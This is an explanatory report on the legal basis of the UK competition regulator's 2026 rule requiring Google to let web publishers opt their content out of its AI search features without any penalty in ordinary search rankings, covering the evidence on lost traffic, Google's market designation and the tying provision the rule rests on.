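# The Legal Basis of the UK Requirement That Google Let Publishers Opt Out of AI Search

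## How Google uses web content in AI search, and why publishers could not refuse

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed a binding rule on Google called the Publisher Conduct Requirement. Google must let anyone who publishes on the web keep content that Google collects for search out of its generative AI, and it must not penalise them in ordinary search results for doing so. The CMA acted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the Act), which lets it set rules, called conduct requirements, for firms to which it has given strategic market status (SMS). It gave Google this status for general search services in October 2025. According to the CMA's short guide for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), this is the first conduct requirement the CMA has imposed.

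The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1)* (the Notice), which contains the binding text, defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, so the term covers a plumber with a website as well as a national newspaper. Publishers have long let Google copy their pages, and in return Google lists those pages and sends them readers, from whom they earn advertising revenue, subscriptions or sales. Generative AI changed this exchange because Google can now use the same copies to answer readers' questions on its own page.

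### One crawler, several uses

Google collects web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Its main crawler is Googlebot. According to the CMA's consultation document of 28 January 2026, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google shows the pages Googlebot collects as ordinary ("organic") search listings, uses them in AI features inside search and AI products outside it, and develops the underlying models with them. A website that admits Googlebot for the listings therefore admits it for the other uses too. If Google used a separate crawler for each purpose, a publisher could admit one and block another, but the CMA later decided not to require separate crawlers.

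Google's two main generative AI products within search are AI Overviews and AI Mode. An AI Overview is a generated answer that Google adds to the results page for some queries, usually near the top, with links to the pages it drew on. AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation in which one of Google's Gemini models answers the user's questions and follow-ups. The CMA calls these search generative AI features and distinguishes them from Google's broader generative AI services, such as the Gemini assistant and the Vertex AI API, which lets other companies build on Google's models.

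The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that AI Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026). AI Overviews depend on the web more directly than a chatbot that answers only from its training. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) classes them as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and then writes an answer from them.

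Suppose a consumer magazine publishes a guide to replacing a gas boiler. Google's crawler, Googlebot, copies the guide, and Google adds it to its index, the database it searches when someone types a query. The guide then appears in search results as a link with a snippet, a line or two of descriptive text.

Google may also use the guide for training. It builds its Gemini foundation models by adjusting billions of internal values until the model predicts very large amounts of text well, and that text can include the guide. The guide then has a general influence on the model, but it is not stored as a page that Google can later look up and delete. According to the CMA's final decision of 3 June, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google said it could not feasibly remove content it had already put into the models that write AI answers in search.

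The models behind AI Overviews derive from the Gemini family, and Google adapts them to search by fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower job. Google may use the boiler guide again at this stage. In its submissions to the CMA, Google argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not which current information to display, and so creates no substitute for the publisher's site. It also said that search uses fine-tuned models to interpret queries and rank pages. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, its published reading of the rule, treat fine-tuning as a form of training.

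Grounding happens later, when somebody asks a question. The CMA describes it as formulating and fact-checking responses. When a user types "how long does it take to replace a boiler", Google retrieves the guide along with other pages, and the model writes an answer based closely on them. The guide may appear beside the answer as a source. This use competes most directly with the magazine, because a reader who has the answer may never visit the site. It is also the easiest to stop, because once Google no longer retrieves the guide for AI answers, the model writes the next answer without it, whatever it learned in training.

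### The three controls in January 2026

A website can give Google instructions through robots.txt, a text file in the site's root directory, or through a tag in the code of an individual page. Robots.txt suits rules for a whole site or a section of it. When the CMA opened its consultation, publishers had three main ways to keep content out of Google's AI, two using tags and one using robots.txt.

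The most drastic option was the noindex tag, which keeps a page out of Google's index and therefore out of organic listings, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The publisher loses all the search traffic to that page. The CMA cites one publisher's internal projection that losing all organic traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscription revenue.

A publisher could instead use nosnippet, which keeps the page in the listings but removes the snippet, the descriptive text under the link. Google told the CMA that it does not use pages with this tag to create AI Overviews, so publishers could use it to refuse. But people use the snippet to decide whether to click. In a February 2019 blog post, Google reported that showing less detail about publishers' content, in a display broadly like the one nosnippet produces, cut traffic to publishers by 45%.

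That figure is useful, but it predates generative AI in Google's search, so it shows what a link loses without a snippet on a page of other links, not on a page that opens with an AI answer. Google also published it while arguing for changes to the EU's copyright directive, when it had an interest in showing how much snippets were worth to publishers. The CMA cited internal Google data alongside the 2019 figure but redacted the results from the public document. Publishers' behaviour is consistent with a large loss, since Liu found that only 0.2% of the listings in a large sample of US results pages had no snippet.

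The third control, Google-Extended, did not affect a site's place in search, but it also did not keep the site's content out of AI Overviews. Google introduced it in September 2023 as a setting in robots.txt. It lets a site refuse the use of its content for training future Gemini models and for grounding outside search, for example in the Gemini assistant, and Google states that it does not use the setting as a ranking signal. Google still used the content of sites that blocked Google-Extended to ground answers inside search. Liu's data cover the period before 31 August 2026, when Google opened a new setting to all websites. When a results page had an AI Overview and ranked a site in the top ten, the overview cited the site 40% of the time if it blocked Google-Extended and 47% of the time if it blocked no AI crawler. Google-Extended also did not let publishers refuse the use of their content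 to fine-tune the models within search, and several publishers told the CMA that they could not tell which of Google's other products it covered.

So a publisher could refuse grounding in search only by damaging its own search listing. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the CMA in 2025 that giving up crawling for search to stay out of AI Overviews was "not commercially viable", as Liu notes. Economists would call this a tie, because Google gave websites a place in search, which they could not do without, on condition that they also supplied material for its AI answers. The CMA saw two harms: publishers were less able to earn money from their content, and Google obtained content for AI answers in a way that its competitors could not match.

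### Referrals and lost clicks

How much this matters to publishers depends on how much they rely on Google and how AI answers affect their traffic. The CMA analysed data from 13 responses by news and press publishers. Google Search and Google Discover, the company's feed of suggested articles, together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. Few businesses could easily cope with losing a source that large. The sample is small, though, and the CMA withheld the publishers' names. The figure also covers only the press, while the requirement protects every kind of website.

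The CMA had evidence on lost clicks from a randomised controlled trial run by Google. For queries that would trigger an AI Overview, Google chose at random who would see the overview, then compared clicks on organic results with and without it. Clicks fell when the overview appeared. The CMA withheld the percentage from the published document, along with the size of the fall across all searches and a factor that the experiment did not take into account.

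Independent researchers have since published similar experiments. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and had them use a Chrome extension on their desktop computers for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 organic results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people for whom the extension hid it. Searches were 33% more likely to end without any click in the group that saw overviews.

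On searches that triggered no overview, both groups clicked at about the same rate, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between the people in them. The result is also more convincing because clicks on advertisements did not change. The effect was concentrated in searches where the overview appeared at the top of the page. Users who never saw overviews were no less satisfied with their searches. A third group, whom the extension redirected to AI Mode, clicked through to publishers even less, but so many of them left the study or worked around the extension that the researchers treat this finding as exploratory. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%. Liu cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues (2026), that also found a fall of about 40%.

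These experiments are better evidence than the earlier comparisons. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used records of a panel's browsing and found that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits. But Google chooses which queries get an overview, and a simple factual question may draw few clicks with or without one, so the gap alone cannot show how the overview affected clicks.

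In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages around the time AI Overviews arrived in the US. They also found a loss of traffic. Other researchers found that activity rose in Reddit communities that overviews could cite, so the effect probably differs between kinds of site. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* mentions the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90% following the arrival of AI Overviews, though one site's decline can have many causes.

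Google disputes that clicks to websites have generally declined. In an August 2025 post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the user does not quickly return to the results. A company spokesperson told MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, that a Pew Research Center study, which had reported the same 8% and 15%, used a flawed method and queries that did not represent search traffic.

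Reid's claim and the experimental results can both be true, because Reid was describing total clicks from all searches, while the experiments measured clicks per search when an overview appears. If overviews lead people to search more, as Google says they do, the total could hold steady even as each search sends fewer visitors. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between their two groups, though two weeks may be too short for habits to change. Their participants were also American desktop users, so the exact percentage may not carry over to phones or to the UK. Since Reid wrote, the share of US searches that show an overview has nearly tripled, according to Similarweb. Even if total clicks are stable, some sites could be losing many clicks while others gain them.

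Google's own trial and both independent experiments found a loss for searches that show an AI Overview. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about the size of the loss across the whole web.

### Legal steps, January 2025 to March 2027

The dates up to March 2026 come from the CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*. The later dates come from the Notice and the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3)*, which sets Google's reporting duties.

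- 14 January 2025: The CMA opens its investigation into whether Google has SMS in general search.
- 24 June 2025: The CMA proposes to designate Google and publishes a roadmap of possible measures.
- 10 October 2025: The CMA designates Google as having SMS in general search services.
- 28 January 2026: The CMA opens its consultation on the draft requirement.
- 18 March 2026: The CMA publishes the responses to the consultation.
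- 3 June 2026: The CMA imposes the Publisher Conduct Requirement.
- 3 December 2026: Most of Google's duties take effect.
- 3 January 2027: Google's first compliance report is due.
- 3 March 2027: The duty to offer a page-level control takes effect.

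## How Google was designated under the 2024 Act

The CMA had to designate Google, which it did on 10 October 2025, before it could impose the Publisher Conduct Requirement. The designation did not itself oblige Google to change how it treats publishers, because the Act contains no rules that apply automatically to designated firms. In its final decision, *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), the CMA said that designation "does not find or assume wrongdoing". It had to establish only how powerful Google is in search and how long that power is likely to last.

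### The tests in the Act

Sections 2 to 7 of the Act set the conditions for designation. The firm must carry out a digital activity linked to the UK, such as providing a service over the internet. In that activity, it must have both substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. Its group's turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

Google passed the turnover test easily. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of $350 billion (about £274 billion) for 2024, and the CMA put its UK revenue at between £10 billion and £20 billion. The Act also requires a link to the UK, which can be a significant number of UK users, business carried on in the UK, or a likely immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. The CMA found all three. As evidence of the effect on trade, it quoted Google's description of Search as a "vital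 resource for UK businesses of all sizes".

The CMA also had to describe the digital activity, which took more work because the description determines which products the designation covers. Competition authorities normally start by defining a market, meaning the products customers would switch between if prices rose. The Act drops that step, and the CMA instead describes what the firm does. It identified two services: general search, which searches the web and can draw on other sources to return information on any subject, and search advertising, which lets advertisers reach the people searching. The Act allows the CMA to treat two activities as one if a firm can combine them for a specific purpose. Advertising pays for a search service that users get free, and Google supported joining the two. The CMA calls the combination general search services.

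Google wanted the description of general search narrowed to services whose "primary purpose" is to search the web. It argued that this would make clear which products future rules could affect. The CMA refused because it had already listed the products in scope and could clarify each rule's reach when imposing it.

For strategic significance, the Act lists four conditions and requires only one:

- the firm has significant size or scale in the activity;
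- a significant number of other businesses use the activity in their own work;
- the firm could extend its market power to a range of other activities;
- the firm can determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave.

The CMA relied on Google's scale and on the number of businesses that depend on it. Google Search receives between five and ten queries a day for every person in the UK, and more than 200,000 firms and other organisations bought its search advertising in 2024. Most very large online services would probably meet at least one of these conditions, so designation depends mainly on the test of market power.

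### Market power and barriers to entry

Under the CMA's guidance, market power is substantial when a firm faces no strong competitive constraints, and entrenched when that power is more than transient. Section 5 of the Act requires the CMA to look at least five years ahead and take account of developments it could expect or foresee if it did not designate the firm.

Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK. Its main rival, Microsoft's Bing, has less than 5%, and the CMA found that no traditional search engine had grown materially relative to Google for at least fifteen years. Most smaller search engines buy their results, usually from Bing, instead of searching the web themselves. Bing and the search engines that depend on it together handle less than 10% of queries.

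A high share would matter less if a new competitor could easily enter. The CMA found several barriers:

- **Cost of an index.** Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages, and Microsoft has the only other large English-language one.
- **Distribution.** Google has agreements that make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In a 2020 market study, the CMA found that these covered almost all mobile devices in the UK.
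- **Data.** Google learns from what people search for and which results they click. Its advantage is greatest for unusual queries, which a smaller search engine may hardly ever see.
- **Advertising.** More users attract more advertisers, whose money pays for further investment in search.
- **Other products.** Through Android and Chrome, Google influences how people reach a search engine and collects data that rivals may not have.

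One piece of evidence for Google's market power came from the US government's monopoly case against the company, where the court cited a 2020 Google study indicating that it would not lose significant search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. Users pay nothing for search, so being able to make it worse without losing much revenue is the nearest equivalent to being able to raise its price.

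### AI assistants as rivals

Google argued that the CMA had not fully assessed competition from AI assistants such as ChatGPT. It pointed to their rapid growth and venture capital funding, and said the CMA should have examined market trends, projections, share prices and research spending.

People in the UK sent ChatGPT between one and two billion queries in June 2025, according to the CMA. That was equivalent to 10–15% of the queries Google Search received, up from less than 5% in December 2024. If every query to an AI assistant counts as a search, Google's share had fallen to roughly 70–80%.

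But people also use assistants for tasks they would not bring to a search engine, such as writing code or drafting a letter. The CMA therefore gave most weight to queries that an assistant answers with the help of a search index. The number of these queries was less than 5% of the number Google Search handled, and on this measure Google's share stayed above 90%. AI Overviews alone appeared on more queries than ChatGPT received in total.

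This measure probably understates the competition. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the boiling point of ethanol may get an answer from the model's training, without a search, and still have no reason to visit Google. The CMA's survey of smartphone owners avoids that problem because it covered the tools people used, regardless of how those tools worked. About 17% said they would most often use an AI assistant for at least one of four kinds of search, compared with 97% for a traditional search engine. In separate interviews, even regular users of AI assistants said they still used search engines.

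The CMA also considered that Google can respond to AI assistants by adding AI answers to a product people already use, while a rival assistant has to persuade them to change their habits. Assistants face many of the same barriers as search engines, such as default settings and access to data. Google's internal documents, which the CMA redacted heavily, showed that the company was monitoring the threat, but the CMA did not read them as showing that Google expected assistants to substantially disrupt its position within five years.

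Google also objected over the burden of proof. Under the CMA's guidance, if a firm has substantial market power now and no "clear and convincing evidence" suggests it will lose that power, this generally supports a finding that the power is entrenched. Google said this amounted to a presumption against it. The CMA replied that it had weighed the evidence on the balance of probabilities, with no presumption either way, and did not have to prove that Google's power would definitely last five years.

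Google's objection has some force. In practice, a firm with a long record of market power has to explain why the future will be different. That burden matters little for Bing, where fifteen years of evidence point the same way. It matters more for AI assistants, because nobody in 2025 could have had clear evidence of how people would search in 2030. The CMA's figures end in June 2025, after six months in which ChatGPT's volume relative to Google had at least doubled. The conclusion about AI assistants is probably the part of the designation most likely to look wrong later.

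### Which products the designation covers

A designation applies to an activity, not to a whole company. The CMA listed the main Google products that fall inside and outside it.

| Google product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes | Google builds them into Search and runs them on its search technology |
| Top Stories and the News tab | Yes | They are part of Google Search |
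| Discover | Yes | It can draw on the full range of pages in Google's index |
| Google News | No | It shows only pages from news sources |
| Search tools that Google supplies to other websites | Sometimes | They count only when the website sets them to search the whole web |
| Gemini assistant | No | It uses search results as one of many inputs |
| Vertex AI | No | Its customers can use Google's search results, but it does not itself provide general search |

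Google agreed that the designated activity should include AI Overviews and AI Mode, and told the CMA that they are "deeply embedded within the Search infrastructure". Nobody who responded to the consultations argued for excluding them. Google is therefore carrying on the designated activity when it uses a magazine's boiler guide to write an AI Overview.

The Gemini assistant was more contentious. DMG Media, the Guardian Media Group, the News Media Association and a group of competition economists wanted it included, while the consumer group Which? and others agreed with leaving it out.

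For a minority of prompts, Gemini grounds its answer in Google Search results, which it combines with other material. The CMA concluded that in these cases Gemini uses general search rather than providing it.

It then looked at how people use assistants. Depending on the task, between 5% and 9% of consumers used one frequently or most often to find a product, a simple fact or a particular website. Prompts to Gemini amounted to less than 1% of queries on Google Search.

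The evidence on use is a better reason for the exclusion than the technical evidence. An AI Overview also consists of text that a model writes from search results, so the technical difference between the two products is fairly small. The CMA acknowledged that the technical evidence and the evidence on use were "to some extent in tension". The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, pointed out that Google could easily change several of the features the CMA relied on.

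The CMA kept the option of adding Gemini to the designation later, and promised to hold a public consultation before deciding. Google wanted it to reopen the question only if key facts changed, for example if Google branded and sold Gemini together with Search and Gemini became the leading assistant. The CMA did not accept this condition. Under the Act, however, it can revise a designation only while the activity stays substantially the same. It could therefore add Gemini's search uses, but would need a new investigation to designate Google for AI assistants in general.

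Gemini and Vertex AI are outside the designation, but the CMA can still regulate them through some types of conduct requirement, which can also cover products outside the designated activity.

### How long the designation lasts

Under section 18 of the Act, a designation lasts five years, starting on the day after the CMA gives the firm its decision notice. Google's designation therefore runs until 10 October 2030, unless the CMA extends it under section 104 or revokes it early.

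To revoke or renew the designation, the CMA must carry out a further investigation. It can start one at any time, but must start one at least nine months before the designation ends, so by January 2030. It then has nine months to decide. If it misses that deadline, the Act treats the designation as revoked. The CMA can also use the investigation to designate Google for a similar or connected activity, which could be important if people move from search engines to assistants.

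A conduct requirement normally ends when the designation behind it ends. If the CMA revokes the designation, it can keep obligations in place temporarily to manage the change, but only in a way it considers fair and reasonable. If it renews the designation, it can carry over existing requirements, with or without changes. Publishers' right to keep their content out of Google's AI therefore depends on the CMA finding again, by 2030, that Google's power in search is entrenched.

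### The older route: proving abuse of dominance

The CMA can designate a firm under the 2024 Act without defining a market or proving abuse. Before the Act, its main tool against a powerful firm's conduct was Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. To use Chapter II here, the CMA would have had to define a market, show that Google dominated it, and prove that Google's treatment of publishers was an abuse.

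Google argued that substantial market power must mean at least as much power as dominance does under the 1998 Act. The CMA accepted that its evidence could also be relevant to dominance, but said the comparison was unhelpful because Parliament had created a separate test. The wording of the law supports the CMA, because Parliament expressly gave "significant market power" the same meaning as dominance in the Communications Act 2003 but did not define "substantial market power" that way in the 2024 Act.

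The new route also gave the CMA a fixed period of nine months to decide whether to designate Google. If it had missed the deadline, the Act would have treated it as having decided not to. According to the CMA's timetable, the deadline was 13 October 2025, and the CMA designated Google three days before that. It imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement less than eight months later. Designation involves no judgement on Google's past conduct. It carries no fine, and it does not establish that Google wronged publishers before the requirement took effect.

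The European Commission is using the older kind of law to address much the same problem. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI under the EU's ban on abuse of dominance. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing, and it can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue if it finds an infringement.

By the summer of 2026 the Commission was examining a control that Google had announced in June, when the CMA imposed its requirement. *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reported that officials were questioning publishers about the control. Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026) gives 28 August as the deadline for replies to their questionnaire. If the Commission decides that the control solves the problem,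 the UK requirement will have helped to settle the EU case, though Google could still face a penalty for its earlier conduct.

In August a French press trade association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for the content it uses in AI Overviews (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026). In October five French publisher groups gave the Commission evidence from the French launch on 22 July (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). The investigation was still open at the end of October.

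The EU also has a law closer to the UK's, the Digital Markets Act, which places obligations on large "gatekeeper" firms without requiring proof of abuse. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, the European Commission found that Google had broken this law by ranking its own services, such as flight and shopping comparison, more favourably in search results. That case is separate from the investigation into AI.

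## The power used to impose the requirement

Designation allowed the CMA to make rules for Google's search business but did not require it to, as the CMA's *Introduction to the Consultation* (2026) explains. Any rule it makes must serve a purpose set out in section 19 of the Act and belong to a type listed in section 20.

The Publisher Conduct Requirement meets the first condition fairly easily. The second is harder to meet because section 20 mentions neither opt-outs nor AI. The CMA therefore treated the opt-out as a rule against tying, which stops Google from requiring publishers to take part in its AI products in order to appear in its search engine.

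### The conditions in section 19

Under section 19, *Power to impose conduct requirements*, the CMA imposes a rule by giving the firm a notice, which the CMA must publish as soon as reasonably practicable. It can vary the rule later by giving the firm a revised notice. Each rule must govern how the firm behaves "in relation to a relevant digital activity", which here means general search services. The CMA therefore cannot use section 19 to regulate everything Google does, although a rule about search may affect other products.

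The CMA must also consider the rule proportionate for the purposes of at least one of three statutory objectives, taking into account what the rule is meant to achieve. Parliament wrote the objectives in general terms, so the CMA sets a narrower aim for each rule and judges proportionality against that aim. Here, it aimed to give publishers enough control over their content, information about its use, and trust in how Google credits it to make "properly informed and meaningful decisions" about how they deal with Google in search.

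The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* relies on two of the three objectives. The fair dealing objective, in section 19(6), is that users of the designated activity are treated fairly and can interact with the firm "on reasonable terms". The trust and transparency objective, in section 19(8), is that users have the information they need to understand the firm's services and their terms, and to make properly informed decisions about whether and how to deal with the firm.

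The CMA took most of the wording of its aim from section 19(8) and added the word "meaningful". The addition matters because information alone would not have solved the publishers' problem. A magazine could know exactly how Google used its boiler guide in AI Overviews and still be unable to refuse that use without damaging its search listing. The right to refuse therefore rests mainly on fair dealing, while the duties to provide information rest more naturally on trust and transparency.

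The CMA did not rely on the open choices objective in section 19(7), which is that users can choose "freely and easily" between the firm's services and those of other firms. An opt-out for websites does little to help a person switch from Google to Bing. In January 2026, the CMA proposed a separate rule to make switching easier, which would require Google to show people a screen offering a choice of search engines.

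The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) argued that the January proposals as a whole would fail to promote either fair dealing or open choices among search providers. It said they addressed the effects of Google's market power but left in place the main cause, Google's default agreements with other companies. This is a serious criticism of the package, but it does not undermine the legal basis of the publisher rule, because the Act requires a rule to serve one objective and does not require the CMA to start with the cause of a firm's power.

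Under section 19(10), before imposing a rule, the CMA also "must have regard in particular to the benefits for consumers" that it thinks likely to result, directly or indirectly. Indirect benefits matter here because it is mostly businesses that gain first. The CMA expects consumers to gain later, from more and better web content, from AI answers whose sources they can check, and from stronger competition between AI services once Google loses an advantage in obtaining content.

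Google reads this duty as demanding more. While opposing a separate draft rule on fair ranking, it wrote in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) that the CMA should establish "conclusively" that its rules were likely to benefit consumers. It also quoted a minister who had told Parliament that consumer benefit was "a central focus of the digital markets regime". The minister's statement supports giving these benefits considerable weight, but section 19(10) requires the CMA to have regard to the benefits it considers likely and sets no standard of proof. If the evidence of benefit is weak, Google has a better argument under proportionality, which requires the CMA to justify the burden it places on the firm.

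### The closed list in section 20

The second condition limits what kind of rule the CMA can make. Section 20, *Permitted types of conduct requirement*, lists thirteen types. Five require a firm to do things such as trade on fair and reasonable terms or handle complaints effectively. The other eight prevent conduct such as favouring its own products, restricting interoperability or "using data unfairly". The CMA cannot add to the list, but the Secretary of State can do so through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve.

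The CMA used three of the thirteen:

- **Section 20(3)(d)** covers rules that prevent a firm from "requiring or incentivising" users of one of its products to use its other products alongside the designated service.
- **Section 20(2)(c)** covers rules that oblige a firm to give users "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information about the relevant digital activity".
- **Section 20(2)(e)** covers rules that oblige a firm to present "any options or default settings" so that users can make "informed and effective decisions in their own best interests".

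The table shows which type the CMA assigned to each operative paragraph of the Notice. In the third column, "search" means search generative AI features and "broader" means Google's broader generative AI services.

| Paragraph | Subject | AI products covered | Permitted type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Controls over training and grounding | Search and broader | 20(3)(d) |
| 4 | Controls over grounding for directories and single pages | Search | 20(3)(d) |
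| 5 | Updating the controls and not circumventing them | Search and broader | 20(3)(d) |
| 6 | Information about uses of content and about the controls | Search and broader | 20(2)(c) and 20(2)(e) |
| 7 | Figures on how people engage with content | Search | 20(2)(c) |
| 8 | Attribution, and information about attribution and factuality | Search | 20(2)(c) |
| 9 | No penalty in ordinary search for using the controls | Search and broader | 20(3)(d) |

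Every part of the requirement that gives publishers a choice depends on section 20(3)(d). Section 20(2)(e), which concerns how a firm presents options, probably could not replace it, because it does not clearly allow the CMA to make a firm create new options. If a court rejected the CMA's reading of section 20(3)(d), Google could stop having to offer the controls, while publishers kept a right to information about them.

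Section 20(3) of the statute is about preventing conduct, while paragraph 3 of the Notice obliges Google to build and offer something. The words "for the purpose of", which introduce both halves of the list, probably reconcile the two, because a duty to provide a way out can serve the purpose of preventing a firm from locking people in.

### Treating the opt-out as a rule against tying

In the usual example of a tie, a buyer who wants product A must also buy product B. A publisher buys nothing from Google when Googlebot copies its pages, so it is less obvious that section 20(3)(d) applies.

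When setting out the permitted types of requirement, the CMA concludes in one sentence that the controls prevent Google from requiring or incentivising publishers to use its generative AI alongside its "traditional search engine". The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) adds footnotes on the meaning of "user" and on the Explanatory Notes, the government's official commentary on the Act. This report reconstructs the rest of the argument from the Act's definitions, and a court might put it differently.

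**Publishers as users of search.** Under section 118, a "user" can be any person, including a company. "Using" a service covers dealing with it "in any way, directly or indirectly", and it is enough that something the person does interacts with the service. A magazine that publishes a boiler guide, lets Googlebot crawl its site and sets instructions in robots.txt is interacting with Google's search engine. It does not have to type queries or pay a fee to meet the definition.

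In economic terms, a publisher looks more like a supplier than a user. In its response to the consultation, the campaign group Movement for an Open Web called Google a "monopsonist purchaser", meaning a buyer whose suppliers have nobody else to sell to. The term describes well how Google obtains material for AI answers. This does not defeat the CMA's argument, because nothing in section 118 prevents a supplier from also being a user. Publishers also receive a service from Google in the ordinary sense, because it lists their pages and sends them readers.

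The argument is more strained when it treats publishers as users of Google's AI. Section 20(3)(d) requires the same publisher to "use" the second product too, but when Google retrieves the boiler guide to write an AI Overview, the magazine does nothing new. Google chooses the page, copies the information and writes the answer.

The definition is again the CMA's best support, because the words "in any way" probably make it wide enough to cover the magazine. The magazine publishes the guide and allows a crawler to read it, and this activity interacts indirectly with AI Overviews because the guide becomes part of an answer. The overview may also link to the magazine and send it some readers.

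But a reading this wide needs a limit. If supplying information indirectly is always "use", a restaurant could be a user of AI Overviews because a stranger reviewed it on a website that Google crawled. A court might want to avoid that result, and it could reasonably require users to do something themselves to interact with the service. The restaurant would not meet that test, but publishers would, because they put the content on the web and decide whether to let Google crawl it.

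**Requirement or incentive.** The facts here favour the CMA. In January 2026 publishers had two main ways to keep a page out of AI Overviews, noindex and nosnippet. Noindex also removed the page from search results, so publishers who needed search traffic had no real choice. Nosnippet weakened their listings, which gave them a strong reason to stay in AI Overviews. Google imposed these conditions through the design of its controls rather than by contract, but nothing in section 20(3)(d) limits it to contracts.

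The ban on retaliation in paragraph 9 fits for the same reason. If Google lowered a site's ranking because the site had opted out, the site would have an incentive to opt back in. The ban on circumvention in paragraph 5 fits less closely, because Google could pay another company to copy a publisher's pages without pressing the publisher to use anything. That ban is easier to defend as protection for the controls in paragraph 3, which would have little effect without it.

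The statute refers to the use of a firm's "other products" alongside the designated service. AI Overviews belong to the designated service, so Google could argue that they are part of search and therefore cannot be tied to it. Google made a similar point when it opposed separate traffic figures for each AI feature, telling the CMA that Search was an integrated product and "not merely a collection of separable features".

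Paragraph 191 of the Explanatory Notes addresses this problem. As the CMA quotes it, the permitted type also covers a firm that requires or incentivises the use of "one part of the designated activity" alongside another. The Notes give the example of an app store and a payment service. Both can belong to the same designated activity, but an app developer who needs the store to reach customers may prefer to take payments some other way.

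The comparison with search is close because publishers want ordinary listings, but many would rather not have their pages used for AI answers. In tying cases under ordinary competition law, authorities often ask whether customers would want one product without the other, and publishers clearly would. Paragraph 191 therefore lets the CMA hold two positions that might otherwise conflict. When designating Google, it treated AI Overviews as part of search because Google builds them into it, but for tying it treats them as a separate part that Google could offer on separate terms.

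The comparison is weaker on the meaning of "use". A developer who has to adopt a payment service uses it in the everyday sense, because the developer connects its app to the service and its customers' money passes through it. A publisher whose page helps to ground an AI answer has a much more passive role. Paragraph 191 supports the CMA on whether there are two separate products, but it does not settle whether the publisher uses the second one.

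The Notes also carry less authority than the Act because Parliament does not enact them. Government officials write them to explain a law, and courts can consult them to understand its context. The Notes could not extend section 20(3)(d) to two parts of one activity if the section's words clearly excluded them, but those words do not. The Act defines a "product" as goods, services or digital content, which is broad enough to include a feature within a larger service.

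The CMA's Notice does not cite two other provisions of section 20 that might seem more natural. Section 20(3)(g), on "using data unfairly", describes in everyday language the publishers' complaint that Google collected their pages for one purpose and used them for another. Section 20(2)(a), on fair and reasonable terms, is also close, and it is the obvious basis for any future rule on payment.

One possible reason is that both would have required the CMA to say what counts as fair. A rule based on unfair use of data would invite an argument about whether Google was entitled to use the pages at all, which is close to a copyright question. The tying provision avoids this because the CMA has to show only that Google makes one product a condition of another, or rewards publishers for accepting both. However, relying on this provision requires an unusually wide meaning of "use".

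### Reaching Gemini and Vertex AI

Paragraph 3 of the Notice lets publishers keep their content out of the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, although both are outside the designation. The requirement is still connected to search because it protects Search Content, which Google collects with Googlebot or any other crawler that gathers content from the open web for general search.

The rule governs what Google does with material it obtains through the designated activity. It does not control Gemini's price, its design or which questions it may answer. The rule therefore probably concerns conduct "in relation to" search, as section 19 requires.

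Section 20(3)(d) is easier to apply to Gemini than to AI Overviews. The "other products" that a firm pushes on its users can be any of its products, including those outside the designated activity. Gemini is clearly separate from Google Search, so the CMA does not need to rely on paragraph 191. Section 20(3)(c) also allows rules about a firm's "activities other than the relevant digital activity" where those activities could strengthen its position in the designated activity, so Parliament expected some rules to have effects outside the designation.

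The CMA had proposed that Google publish information on factuality, meaning how often AI answers are correct. In opposing this, Google objected to the reach of the draft. It argued that publishing the information would weaken Gemini against rival assistants in markets where Google does not have substantial and entrenched market power, and that Parliament had deliberately not given the CMA power to intervene in such markets. Google called this limit "essential" to the Act.

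The CMA accepted part of the practical complaint. It removed its reference to factuality metrics, recognising that a duty imposed only on Google could put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factuality, but only for AI features within search. The duties on attribution and engagement figures are also limited to those features. Outside search, Google must offer and maintain the controls and explain how it uses Search Content.

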